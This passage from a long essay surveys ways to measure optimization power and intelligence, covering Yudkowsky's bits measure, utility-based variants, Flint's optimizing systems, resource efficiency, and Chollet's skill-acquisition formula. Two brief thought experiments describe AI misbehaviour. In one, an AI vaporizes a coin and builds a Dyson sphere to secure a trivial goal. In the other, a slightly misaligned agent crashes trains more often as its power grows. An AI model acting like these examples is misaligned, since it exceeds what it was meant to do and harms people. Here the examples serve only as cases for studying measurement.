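| Worst | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Yudkowsky used a logarithm because the probabilities get very small. Someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's, and a trillion attempts corresponds to only 40 bits. Logarithms also make it possible to add scores from unrelated problems. An agent that scores 3 bits on one problem and 2 on another has a total of 5 bits, because chance would do as well on both one time in 32.

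On this scale, an agent that did nothing useful would still average about 1.1 bits in the example with eight equally likely outcomes, because only the worst outcome scores zero. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Alex Altair (2023) therefore prefers to compare two states. Moving from the fourth-best state to the best counts as 2 bits of optimization, and moving back counts as minus 2.

### Choosing the base measure

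Yudkowsky suggested counting the outcomes when their number is finite, but this can give misleading scores. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposals, imagined a list in which "the laws of physics continue unbroken" is followed by a vast number of ways of breaking them. Anything that ranks the first item highest will get an enormous score for doing nothing. Similarly, suppose a program has to print the smallest number it can, and prints 0. It scores about 33 bits if the printer can handle ten digits and about 66 if it can handle twenty, though the task is no harder.

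The base measure has to reflect what would have happened without the optimizer, and people can judge that differently. Altair's example is a rocket carrying rock samples back to Earth from another planet. The base measure could treat the samples as equally likely to be anywhere in the space around both planets, or it could cover only the places the rocket's fuel could take them, or only orbits that pass through the launch site. The more the observer assumes about the rocket, the less surprising its arrival is and the fewer bits of optimization it counts as. Altair accepts that there is not always an objective choice.

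Another participant in the 2023 discussion described a robot that tidies a room. Its owner thinks the chance of finding the room tidy without the robot is 1 in 2,048, so a tidy room counts as 11 bits of optimization power. Someone else objected that the robot would seem to have no optimization power to an observer who knew everything, because that observer would have expected the tidy room. But the 11 bits come from the chance that the room would be tidy without the robot. The owner could estimate that chance by removing the robot, messing up the room in the same way many times, and counting how often it ended up tidy.

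This answers the objection in principle, but in practice the owner would need thousands of trials to confirm a score of 11 bits and about 10^30 to confirm a score of 100 bits. For any impressive achievement, the base measure therefore has to come from a theory about the world.

It can also be hard to say what "without the optimizer" means. Suppose a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. Under the base measure, the car might turn at random at every junction, but with no driver it would have stayed parked. To get random turns, the visitor has to ignore the fact that a competent person is driving while keeping everything else she knows about the car and the roads. She can do that only if she already knows the driver is the optimizer, so the measure works better for scoring an agent somebody has already identified than for finding one.

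### Working out what an agent wants

An observer usually has to infer an agent's preferences from what it does, and careless inference can make anything look like an optimizer. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring. If the observer decides after seeing the flips that the person flipping the coin wanted exactly that sequence, the observer will credit that person with 30 bits of optimization power.

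Yudkowsky answers that a theory about an agent's goals should shorten the description of what happens by more bits than the theory takes to state. To say that somebody wanted that exact sequence of flips, an observer has to write out the sequence, which takes as many bits as recording the flips. The theory saves no bits, so she has no reason to believe in the goal.

The host's dinners can illustrate a theory that saves more bits than it takes to specify. Suppose something goes wrong every week and leaves only four of the eight outcomes possible, a different four each time, and that the observer can see which four. Without a theory about the host, she needs 2 bits a week to record which of the four occurred. If he always gets his favourite of the four, she could predict every result from his ranking of all eight. There are 40,320 possible rankings, so specifying one takes about 15 bits. Knowing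 the ranking saves her only 10 bits after five weeks, but it saves 40 after twenty, which leaves about 25 for specifying the assumption that there is a capable agent at all.

We can describe a coin that always lands heads without mentioning goals. "The coin wants to land heads" predicts every flip, but so does "the coin always lands heads", which is shorter. We could also describe the host without goals if he served a roast every week whatever happened. His ranking is worth stating because it predicts what he will do when the oven breaks. Yudkowsky's general rule is that talk of goals is useful when an observer can't predict the steps in detail but can predict a narrow final result. He adds that this depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind might predict a human being like the moving parts of a machine and have no use for the idea of goals.

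Yudkowsky wrote that highly optimized events are strong evidence for an optimizer because they would be so surprising otherwise. One commenter pointed out that the observer also has to ask how likely the outcome would be if there were an optimizer. If any optimizer in the area is known to achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though an outcome that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

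*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It discusses a recent measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea and treats a system as goal-directed to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it optimizes for something. In the paper's example, a mouse in a maze always heads for the cheese. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all of these goals predict the same path. If there are two mice, one that walks away from the cheese might have a poor sense of smell or be bluffing. More experiments would rule out some of the possible goals, but there are always finer distinctions to draw. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Yudkowsky could accept much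 of this, since he already treated the attribution of goals as dependent on what the observer knows. But it means that two observers could watch the same agent and assign it different scores without either making a mistake.

### Identical bits, a coin and a repeated puzzle

In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, a reader named Toby tested the measure on two tasks. The first is to output ten million bits so that no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two outputs qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to output ten million bits that form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Many more outputs qualify, so the score is lower. If there were 2^1,000,000 pleasant songs of that length, producing one would score 9,000,000 bits. Yet the second task takes much more work than the first, which needs only a few lines of code.

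Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program immediately and don't notice the mental work of finding it. An agent that could only try outputs at random and get a yes or no from a tester would find the identical bits harder. He concluded that impressiveness is a complicated, human-centred notion, which people should build out of something simpler, such as optimization power. He also conceded that optimization is more natural to talk about across several problems than on one, because describing the goal of a single problem may take as long as describing the output.

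The reply is right about blind search, but few real searches are blind. If the tester also reported the position of the first mismatch, a simple agent could flip that bit each time and finish in fewer than ten million steps. The score would still be 9,999,999 bits, so it can't measure how hard the search was. Yudkowsky told another commenter that he wasn't trying to describe a problem relative to any particular way of searching.

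In a second case, an AI's only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, to power endless checks that nobody has tricked it. It still scores only about 1 bit, because the coin would have avoided heads about half the time anyway and no outcome ranks higher than avoiding heads.

In a similar example from Yudkowsky's post, a switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and it is equally likely to be in either position. Setting it correctly is also worth 1 bit. An agent can therefore get a low score even when it has done a lot or the stakes were high. This is awkward for a measure of intelligence, and two days later Yudkowsky wrote that a good definition should assign a very high level to anything that could build a Dyson sphere.

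One variant he mentioned would handle the coin better. If the observer has a utility function, which measures how much better one outcome is than another, she can rank the agent's possible plans by expected utility and work out what fraction are at least as good as the one it chose. Hardly any plans make heads as unlikely as the Dyson sphere does, so the AI's plan could score many bits.

The third case is a machine that always leaves a simple eight-state puzzle in its best state, which scores 3 bits. If someone scrambles the puzzle and runs the machine again, its total rises to 6 bits because scores on unrelated problems are added, although the machine is no better at puzzles than before. The total makes sense as a record of how much the machine has done, but not as a measure of its ability.

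The commenter who raised this case proposed averaging the score over the outcomes a solver tends to produce. The machine then gets 3 bits however often it runs. A second machine that reaches the best state 60 per cent of the time, and the second best otherwise, gets 2.6. As with Legg and Hutter's expected reward, a lucky run no longer counts as skill. However, the observer can't work out the average from a single outcome, because she has to know how the machine would behave on other occasions.

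### Method, effort and breadth

Calculating an IQ doesn't require knowing what the test-taker wants or what would have happened without her. The answer key provides the ranking, and a reference sample serves as the base measure. Scoring the same test in bits would give quite different information. Suppose a test has sixty questions with eight options each, and the base measure is random guessing. A perfect paper scores 180 bits whoever else has taken the test, which is the kind of absolute scale that Legg and Hutter wanted. But each correct answer is worth 3 bits however many people get it right, so the score doesn't reflect how hard each question is, which psychologists find out by trying the questions on people.

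A comment in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), an online discussion of the measure, makes the same point with two computing problems. The first is to find the number that, added to a given number, produces a given total, which takes only subtraction. The second is to find values that make a complicated logical formula true, and nobody knows an efficient method that works for every problem of this kind. If each problem has one solution among the same number of candidates, solving either earns the same number of bits, so a pocket calculator could score as high as a machine that can solve both.

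A critic in the same discussion objected that the measure ignores limits on time and computing power, so a program that tries every possibility would eventually find the best one and get the highest score. Another participant replied that the measure applies to what a system actually achieves, and a program switched off while still searching has achieved nothing. The critic largely withdrew the objection, but the reply works only for a whole system running on particular hardware for a particular time. An algorithm alone has no score, because exhaustive search can give different results after ten minutes than after ten years.

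The discussion also raised the opposite worry, that a high score might not be worth much. An AI could find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to hit than the best human one but only slightly better. One reply attributed this to the problem being solved. Suppose solutions have values from 0 to 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit then reaches 0.99, and the next hundred bits can add at most 0.01, so even a very powerful optimizer has little to gain.

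The score for one outcome also doesn't measure breadth. Yudkowsky called a program that plays checkers perfectly the most powerful possible optimizer for checkers, but it can't do anything else. Somebody who happens to learn the password to a forgotten bank account gains a lot of optimization power without becoming more intelligent. Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence adds breadth and efficiency, rather than equating intelligence with the number of bits an agent achieves in an arbitrary domain.

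### Measures that use utilities

Because the measure uses only a ranking of outcomes, it can score a gamble above a better action. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely without the agent, and their utilities are 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome. Another gives an even chance of the best and the worst. The first is better, with an expected utility of 3 compared with 2. But if we average the optimization power over the possible results, the first action scores 0.58 bits and the second 0.79.

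*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a version that takes utilities into account. This is hard because utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to all of them, or doubling them, doesn't change which gambles the agent prefers, so it shouldn't change the score either. One proposal, based on work by John Wentworth, fails this test because doubling the utilities doubles the number of bits.

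Another proposal measures every utility from the worst outcome. It asks what share of the expected utility above that level, in the default situation where the agent does nothing, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With eight equally likely outcomes worth 0 to 7, the best one scores 2 bits. Now add a ninth outcome with a utility of minus a million and no chance of ever happening. The best outcome then scores 3 bits, though nothing in the world has changed. (The original post claims that such an outcome can push the score as low as one likes, but by its own formula the score rises towards Yudkowsky's.)

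A follow-up later in 2023 set out requirements for a good measure. A small change in the probabilities or utilities should change the score only slightly. Rescaling the utilities, or adding a constant, should have no effect. An action that leaves expected utility unchanged should score zero, and the more an action raises it, the higher the score should be. The score for a gamble should be the average of the scores for its possible results. Any measure that meets all of these requirements is just the gain in expected utility over the default, in some choice of units. The project's goal was a new concept, like the one Claude Shannon's bits provided for information, and such a measure can't provide one.

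Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the last requirement. His measure is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would let an agent do at least as well as it did. An agent that changes the world drastically gets no extra credit if a small change would have been enough. The measure handles utilities properly, but the score for a gamble is no longer an average. It also gives infinitely many bits for guaranteeing the best of the eight outcomes, while Yudkowsky's gives 3.

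Altair thinks the search for utilities is a mistake. In his view, an agent needs them to choose between gambles, but an observer can recognize optimization just by seeing the world move up a ranking. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that a ranking provides no amounts to add up over time. If one host serves nine perfect dinners and one disaster, and another serves ten merely good dinners, their rankings of single evenings don't determine who did better. The post suggests that Altair's own measures might solve this problem, since bits can be added. But then how much a disaster counts against a perfect dinner depends on the base measure.

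Some recent theory treats optimization power as an input instead of measuring it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer as a rule that takes a starting probability distribution over states of the world, a value for each state, and a power k, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0, the distribution stays the same. As k grows, the expected value never falls, and the probability concentrates on the most valuable states. One such rule multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × value) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

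One example shows what happens when an agent's values differ slightly from people's. The agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings. It values three of them exactly as people do, at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, but it assigns 1 to the setting that makes two trains crash, which people value at 0. If all four settings start out equally likely, the rule above gives a crash a probability of 25 per cent at k = 0, about 70 per cent at k = 10 and more than 99.99 per cent at k = 100. This is a good way to study the effects of increasing power, but it doesn't help find the k of an existing system. Doubling all the values would also have the same effect as doubling k, so k is meaningful only on a fixed scale of values.

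### Optimizing systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization by robustness instead of improbability. Flint calls a system an optimizing system if it tends to move from a broad range of starting points towards a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. For example, a team of builders with materials and a blueprint tends to end up with a house, and if someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders rebuild it. Billiard balls bouncing around a table also come to rest eventually, but they are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they all stop.

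Flint's definition handles some cases that are problems for Yudkowsky's measure. Daniel Filan pointed out that under some definitions a bottle cap would be an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle when the water could have been almost anywhere. If every molecule in half a litre would otherwise have had an independent, even chance of being outside, keeping them all in would amount to about 10^25 bits of optimization. Under Flint's definition the cap isn't an optimizer, because water that gets out has no tendency to go back in. The AI with the coin does count as one, and it looks formidable because almost nothing anyone did could produce heads.

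Flint also does not divide the world into an agent and an environment. Filan had asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since without it the person would earn nothing. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking which part does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. A tree grows towards its full size even after someone cuts off its branches, yet no single part controls its growth. This view is reasonable for trees, but anyone who wants to know how intelligent a particular machine is needs to separate the machine from its environment.

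His account also lacks a single score. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system, and adding a robot that lifts the ball over obstacles makes it a stronger one. But changing one bit of the robot's memory might break it or reverse its goal, while a change that small wouldn't stop the ball from rolling. The system with the robot is therefore more robust to some disturbances and less robust to others, and Flint has no rule for weighing them against each other. An observer has to choose which disturbances count, though she no longer has to choose a base measure.

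Many people also find it odd to call a ball in a valley an optimizer. On its wiki page *Defining optimization*, Dovetail, a research group that studies the foundations of agency, accepts that the ball counts as one but regards agents as the more interesting kind. Dovetail also reports that the field still has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and that people tend to feel they know one when they see it.

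## Efficient cross-domain optimization and the counting of resources

Optimization power alone is a poor definition of intelligence, since a perfect checkers program has plenty of it but can only play checkers. In 2008 Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also requires an agent to succeed at many kinds of problems, or domains, without using too many resources.

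A few years later, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers on AI risk, took up the phrase and defined an agent's intelligence as its ability to achieve "efficient cross-domain optimization of the world" according to its own preferences (Muehlhauser and Salamon 2012). They adopted this definition because two agents can have the same optimization power even when one seems to optimize more intelligently. They also hoped to avoid the objections people raise when discussions of superhuman AI rely on a human-centred idea of intelligence.

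### Breadth

Yudkowsky illustrated breadth with a tiger hunting a man. If the man runs, the tiger follows him. If he hides, it finds him, and if he climbs a tree, it waits underneath. But if he comes back with poisoned meat, the tiger eats it and dies. The tiger is a strong optimizer in a chase, but poisoning belongs to a domain it can't learn about.

A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job. A person can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. Yudkowsky added that Kasparov could easily have beaten Deep Blue by kicking it off the table. A kick takes far less optimization than searching hundreds of millions of moves a second, but Deep Blue had no model of kicks and no way to resist one.

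One reader objected that people fall for poisoned meat too, citing opaque mortgage-backed securities. Yudkowsky replied that selling someone a bad security is more like punching the tiger on the nose, because the victim can understand the trick and fight back, if he thinks of it. His reply is fair, but it makes breadth depend on what an agent could work out rather than on what it does.

The definition also has no list of domains. In the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Toby, who raised the puzzle about identical bits, asked which ones count. It can't be all of them, because of the No Free Lunch theorems. The choice matters because scores in bits add up. Suppose a specialist gets 100 bits in one domain and none in nine others, while a generalist gets 10 bits in each of the ten. Both total 100 bits, so the sum gives no credit for breadth. Favouring the generalist requires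 a further rule, and someone has to decide where one domain stops and the next begins. If chess openings, middlegames and endgames were separate domains, Deep Blue would count as performing well in three domains instead of one. Legg and Hutter's weights at least provide a rule for combining environments, though they depend on the reference machine.

### Why evolution ranks below engineers

Evolution easily passes the test of breadth. Natural selection acts on any gene that affects reproduction, through any chain of causes, and has produced bees, beavers and butterflies. In his earlier post *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky acknowledged that engineers couldn't yet build a butterfly, but he still called evolution stupid by human standards because engineers use vastly less time and material than a global ecosystem of millions of species.

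Humans can design more efficiently than evolution because they search differently. Evolution has to try out its designs on real organisms, millions of times over. According to the biologist Cynthia Kenyon, one hour of a graduate student's work can achieve what a billion years of evolution could not. The student reasons about whole classes of designs and rules most of them out together, instead of imagining quadrillions of organisms one by one.

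Some people argue that evolution must be efficient because it built humans. Yudkowsky thought this confused a designer with its product, since Deep Blue's programmers were not superhuman chess players. A reader made the better objection that evolution has improved its own methods. For example, sexual reproduction combines genes from two parents, and some organisms regulate their mutation rates in response to stress. So evolution is more than blind trial and error, though it is still extremely slow compared with an engineering firm.

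To compare evolution and human engineers on equal terms, Yudkowsky argued that engineers with 3.85 billion years and the chance to run 10^44 experiments would make products far superior to anything in biology. This is plausible, but the engineers would start with brains that evolution had already spent billions of years producing. Whether to count those years as part of what the engineers used is one of the harder questions about resources.

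### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky had once heard a prominent AI researcher suggest measuring an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. He thought this treated resources used as if they were results, and recalled the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that programmers should think of lines of code as lines spent, not lines produced. He suggested instead dividing a system's optimization power by the resources it uses.

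The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote on the same blog, replied that this made little sense. Yudkowsky then gave an example that supports Hanson's objection. One mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but Yudkowsky thought the second was probably much better designed.

A program that guesses at random gains only about one bit each time it doubles the number of guesses, so it needs about 1.1 trillion guesses to reach 40 bits. If each guess takes one operation, the first mind has done no better than random guessing, and doubling its operations would take it to only 41 bits. Random guessing would need about 600 billion times as many operations as the second mind used to reach 80 bits.

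The ratio can also give absurd rankings. A program that makes one random guess and stops averages a little over one bit for one operation. By this measure, it is tens of billions of times as intelligent as the mind that reached 80 bits. A program that keeps guessing appears to get less intelligent the longer it runs, because each extra bit takes twice as many guesses as the one before.

Subtraction would work better than division here. An observer could work out how many bits random search would get on the same budget and count only the surplus. The first mind would then score about 0, the second about 39, and the program with one guess 0. This fits Yudkowsky's statement that random selection is his base case for how easy a problem is.

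But some problems, like the one about identical bits, are easy for almost any method except random search. If the space of solutions slopes smoothly towards the target, natural selection would approach it through small changes, while an engineer would measure how the slope changes and cover most of the distance in one step. Both would do far better than random search, even though the problem isn't hard. When Legg raised this in the comments on *Optimization*, Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty of a problem, the optimization power that goes into solving it and the intelligence behind the solution are three different things. He preferred to discuss difficulty in terms of how hard it is to find a good search method, but this has no absolute answer either.

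Muehlhauser (2013), in *What is Intelligence?*, still recommended "optimization power divided by resources used" as a working definition, though he accepted that it was imprecise.

### Hanson's production function

Hanson's alternative was what economists call a production function, which gives a system's output on a task for every combination of inputs. For a bakery, it would give the number of loaves for any amount of flour, oven space and labour. For a computer program, the inputs might include processing time and memory. The invented example below has one input and two programs working on the same problem.

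| Operations | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 40 bits | 30 bits |
| 2 trillion | 41 bits | 80 bits |
| 4 trillion | 42 bits | 82 bits |

Program A does better on the smallest budget and program B does better on the larger ones, which a single ratio for each program would not show. A reader made a similar point about the minds with 40 and 80 bits, noting that nobody had said how either would do with the other's budget. A human brain with ten times the memory might work better, or the extra information might overwhelm it.

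A production function can also give the value of a little more of one input when the others stay the same, which economists call a partial derivative. Program B averages about 20 bits per trillion operations on the largest budget, but its last two trillion operations added only 2 bits, or 1 bit per trillion. Someone deciding whether to buy more computing time needs the second figure. Yudkowsky objected that a partial derivative also divides output by resources, so he didn't see why it was so much less naive. But a partial derivative doesn't assume that doubling the input should double the output, and that assumption caused the problem in his example.

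His other objections are harder to answer. Economists usually work with things that come in interchangeable units, such as loaves or hours of labour, but the products of thinking generally don't. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and if somebody writes an essay by drawing on a thousand memories, it isn't clear how much resource she has used. Economists can often get round this with market prices, but that leaves the difficult part, valuing the resources, to the people who set the prices. Prices don't help to measure how intelligent a whole economy is.

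An observer can't simply rely on the agent's own valuations of its resources either. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro pointed out that an ideal agent would divide its resources so that it couldn't gain by moving a unit from one task to another. If a mind treats a unit of memory as worth two units of processing, memory may be that valuable, or the mind may be bad at using its processors.

Inventive agents also complicate measurement because they change the production process. Economists tend to measure intermediate steps, but Yudkowsky considered the ability to skip those steps and find another route to the final goal a key part of intelligence. An AI or an economy might even replace money, and a measure in dollars would then stop working.

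Hanson himself recognised some of these difficulties, including how hard it is to say which of a system's inputs and features amount to its intelligence. Researchers had studied how people's output varies with IQ while other inputs stay within a normal range. Even that was difficult, and Hanson didn't know how to extend it to arbitrary systems.

Yudkowsky eventually conceded that "divide by total resources" was hand-waving, a way of telling people to consider resource use. He said he might have to settle for a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of agents and leaves others unranked. If one agent does better than another with the same resources, it ranks higher. If each does better on some budgets, like the two programs in the table, neither ranks above the other. This is a big concession for someone who wanted a quantitative measure, but it seems right, because an agent's performance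 across budgets is a curve, which contains more information than a single number, and two agents' curves can cross.

Much of the debate about how fast AI could improve itself is about the shape of these curves. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes a pessimistic case in which performance grows only with the logarithm of the work put in. Suppose an AI does a trillion units of work on improving itself and gets 40 units back. If it adds those 40 to the trillion, its total return rises by less than a ten-billionth of a unit, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. Against this case, Yudkowsky pointed out that human ancestors' brains do not seem to have needed exponentially more evolution for each improvement, though he called that argument "incredibly oversimplified". Both sides have to discuss returns at different levels of investment, much as Hanson had wanted.

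### The rat with human abilities

Legg and Hutter thought efficiency had no place in the definition of intelligence. Several of the definitions they collected mention limited resources, including one by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who called intelligence the ability to use limited resources optimally to achieve goals. They considered such additions either unnecessary or wrong. If every possible agent has limited computing power, the definition doesn't need to mention the limit. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent because they used so much computing power.

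They also imagined a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. A rat's brain weighs about two grams and a person's about 1,350, so dividing ability by brain weight would make the rat several hundred times as intelligent. A reader of Yudkowsky's proposal similarly compared a supercomputer that thinks like a nine-year-old with a phone that thinks like an eight-year-old using a thousandth of the resources. Most people would say the supercomputer is more intelligent and the phone is more efficient.

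Legg and Hutter still considered efficiency important, and described getting the most intelligence from each unit of computing as a key aim of AI research. They only wanted separate names for intelligence and efficiency, as engineers have for an engine's power and its fuel consumption.

The rat and evolution seem to support opposite conclusions about whether resources should count. It would be strange to give the rat extra credit for its small brain, or to rank evolution above engineers because it eventually made a butterfly. The two cases involve different resources. The rat solves the same problems as the person, with the same information and in the same time, but with less brain tissue. Evolution takes vastly more time and far more attempts than engineers do. When people judge how clever somebody is, they ordinarily make allowances for time, attempts and tools but ignore brain size. If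 that's right, Legg and Hutter's example shows that some resources are irrelevant, not that all of them are.

Universal intelligence already partly accounts for attempts, since mistakes during learning lower an agent's score. Legg and Hutter described fast learners as "data efficient" and approved of rewarding them.

Another way to include efficiency is to make it part of the goal. If the dinner-party host prefers a cheap dinner to an expensive one, a wasteful success ranks lower in his preferences, and the definition of intelligence doesn't need to mention resources. However, evolution has no preference for speed, so this approach doesn't penalize it for being slow. Someone who wants to rank evolution below engineers still has to count resources separately.

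### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how skilled it already is. He worried that developers could use enough training data or built-in knowledge to get a machine to play almost any game well, so that its performance would reflect their work more than its own ability to learn.

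His formula averages over a range of tasks. Leaving out some weights, each task contributes

generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the relevant knowledge a system has at the start, and *experience* is the relevant information it receives during training. *Generalization difficulty* is how far the task goes beyond what the training covered. Chollet defined all three using a measure related to Kolmogorov complexity, so no one can calculate them exactly.

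Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game with a difficulty of 12 units. The first starts with 2 units of relevant knowledge and gets 4 more from practice, so it scores 12 ÷ 6, or 2. The second starts with 10 units and needs 14 more, so it scores 12 ÷ 24, or 0.5. By this measure the first program is four times as intelligent, although both play equally well.

Chollet's formula avoids the rat problem because it counts information and ignores brain tissue. It also leaves out computing power, time and energy, though he suggested that people could include them for particular purposes. If an agent used a billion extra operations and learned nothing from them, its score would fall under Yudkowsky's division but not under Chollet's formula.

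Chollet's definition is also less about achieving goals. A doctor with thirty years of practice would outrank a gifted student on any measure of success at curing people, but Chollet's formula counts much of what she knows against her. This makes sense for a researcher who wants to build machines that can handle new tasks. It's much less suitable for predicting who will achieve their goals, since a slow learner can still know enough to succeed.

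### Computing, tools and earlier design work

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "resources" for very different things: computation and time (such as processor cycles, memory, and minutes of thought), possessions and tools (such as money, laboratories, and hands), and design work already done by programmers, teachers, or evolution. An agent can have plenty of one and very little of the others.

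Yudkowsky counted hands as resources. When a reader objected that his definition would make a man less intelligent if he lost his limbs, Yudkowsky replied that the man would become less powerful, and that he would have to be very intelligent to still get his way without them. This reply works as long as the man can do something. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a brilliant AI on a computer with sensors and a power supply but no way to affect anything outside it. The AI achieves nothing, so dividing its achievement by its resources gives zero, however few resources it uses.

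Tools can make an even bigger difference than limbs. One reader said he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but only a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle on a desert island. His brain would be the same in both places, but the junkyard has parts that other people designed, and the internet has things they found out. Yudkowsky answered that this was why he spoke of optimization *processes* rather than optimizers. A nuclear power station requires an economy and a history of science, as well as the engineers who build it.

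Design work is the hardest resource to count. Once Deep Blue's programmers had finished, they could win as many chess games as they liked by pressing a button. Yudkowsky thought Kasparov should be compared with Deep Blue, which had to search for its moves afresh in each game, rather than with the programmers. But the programmers' years of work helped make those searches so good, and an observer who ignores that work gives the machine credit for other people's discoveries. Including it means deciding where to stop, since the programmers also relied on chip designers, and the chip designers on physicists.

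Yudkowsky and Chollet treat design work in opposite ways. As an alternative to dividing by resources, Yudkowsky suggested measuring how much prior thought it would take to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. An elegant algorithm would score highly because it is hard to invent. In Chollet's formula, whatever the designer builds in lowers the score. Yudkowsky's alternative measures how good a design is, while Chollet's formula measures how much the system can do beyond its design. Both measures are reasonable, but they can rank two machines in opposite orders.

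### Intelligence, wealth and the bank password

Hanson had asked what distinguished optimization power from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky relied on efficiency to distinguish them. Breadth doesn't, because money also works in many domains. A rich fool can host a good dinner, win a lawsuit and build a house by hiring a cook, a lawyer and an architect, without understanding any of their work. One reader described wealth as a way of outsourcing intelligence, since a customer can buy an iPhone instead of designing one.

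Allowing for resources works when somebody simply has a lot of money. An observer can likewise allow for the number of troops when comparing generals, since winning with few takes more skill than winning with many. A harder case, proposed by a commenter, is a village idiot who learns the password to a forgotten bank account. He would then have far more optimization power than Einstein, and neither physical strength nor social position would explain it. He can think of a useful action, logging in, that would never occur to Einstein.

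Before the idiot logs in, the money isn't his, and the only unusual thing he has is the password. Another reader defined a resource as something that an agent can use for several goals, but can't use for one goal and still have for another. By this definition, money and processor time are resources but the password isn't, because he can use it again. Dividing by resources would therefore still rate the idiot as brilliant.

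If information counts as a resource, as it does for Chollet, the idiot gets no credit for getting into the account. A password of ten random letters and digits takes about 60 bits to write down, and logging in by chance would also be worth about 60 bits of optimization power, so he was given as many bits as he achieved. But the same method would count everything a doctor learned from textbooks against her, and most people think that mastering the textbooks took intelligence.

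An agent's measured efficiency also depends on when an observer counts its resources. Suppose two people each buy a hospital for ten million dollars. One inherited the money, and the other started with a thousand dollars and made the rest by trading. If the observer counts what each had on the day of the purchase, they look equally efficient. If she counts what they started with, the trader looks far more impressive, although he may also have spent thirty years on it. Getting resources is often a large part of achieving a goal, so a measure that treats them only as inputs can lower an agent's score for its earlier success.

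The Effective Altruism Forum post *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that power in the real world comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. In its example, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, not because his brain is the best optimizer on Earth. The post also argues that games such as Go and Diplomacy give a misleading impression because their designers made them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. This is a good reason not to infer intelligence from power, but winning trust and office also takes skill, and a goal-achievement definition has to give some credit for it.

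Yudkowsky accepted that intelligence and power can differ. He expected that when two equally intelligent agents compete, the wealthier one will usually win. He recommended talking directly about optimization power when discussing raw impact. He went further in *Optimization*, saying that a discussion of AI's global benefits or harms needs only the idea of a powerful optimization process, since an inefficient AI with enough computers could be just as dangerous as an efficient one.

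IQ testers avoid nearly all of these problems by giving everyone the same resources. In effect, they rank people by their performance on equal resources, which is the kind of ordering Yudkowsky was left with. But they use only one level of resources, so they don't find out how the ranking would change if everyone had twice the time. They also can't equalize every resource, since people bring their own education and genes to the test.

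Giving all test-takers the same resources makes the comparison fair, but it also keeps an IQ test from measuring how people acquire or use resources. Someone who is good at borrowing tools, raising money, delegating or choosing which task to spend time on cannot show it. Bonus points for speed are a small exception, since they reward people for using less time. Outside the test, two people with the same IQ can differ greatly in the resources they obtain and how they use them.

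### Performance per dollar and per experiment

AI researchers often measure efficiency by comparing the cost of achieving the same result. If one AI system scores 75 per cent on a science test at 30 cents a question, and a later system gets the same score at a tenth of a cent, the cost of that score has fallen 300-fold.

By the formula "optimization power divided by resources", the later system is 300 times as intelligent as the earlier one. On Legg and Hutter's view, the two are about equally intelligent and the later one is much cheaper to run. Their description seems more natural, since the later system's answers are no better. A cost in dollars also combines several resources. The price of answering a question can fall because of a better algorithm, a cheaper chip or a company that accepts a lower profit, and only the algorithm has much to do with the system's design.

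A tester could instead count a more specific resource, such as the computing power used to run experiments. Suppose an AI model and a human expert work separately on the same open-ended research problem. Each designs experiments and draws conclusions, and the same coding program runs the experiments for both. If the model gets equally good results but its experiments use half as much computing power, it is twice as efficient with experiments.

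This is closer to what Yudkowsky meant by efficiency than a falling price is. A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them, which was the graduate student's advantage over evolution. Because both use the same coding program, skill at programming can't explain the difference. But the figure covers only the computing used in the experiments. It leaves out the resources used to train the model and educate the expert, so it compares only how well they choose experiments.

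## Instrumental rationality as skill in choosing means to ends

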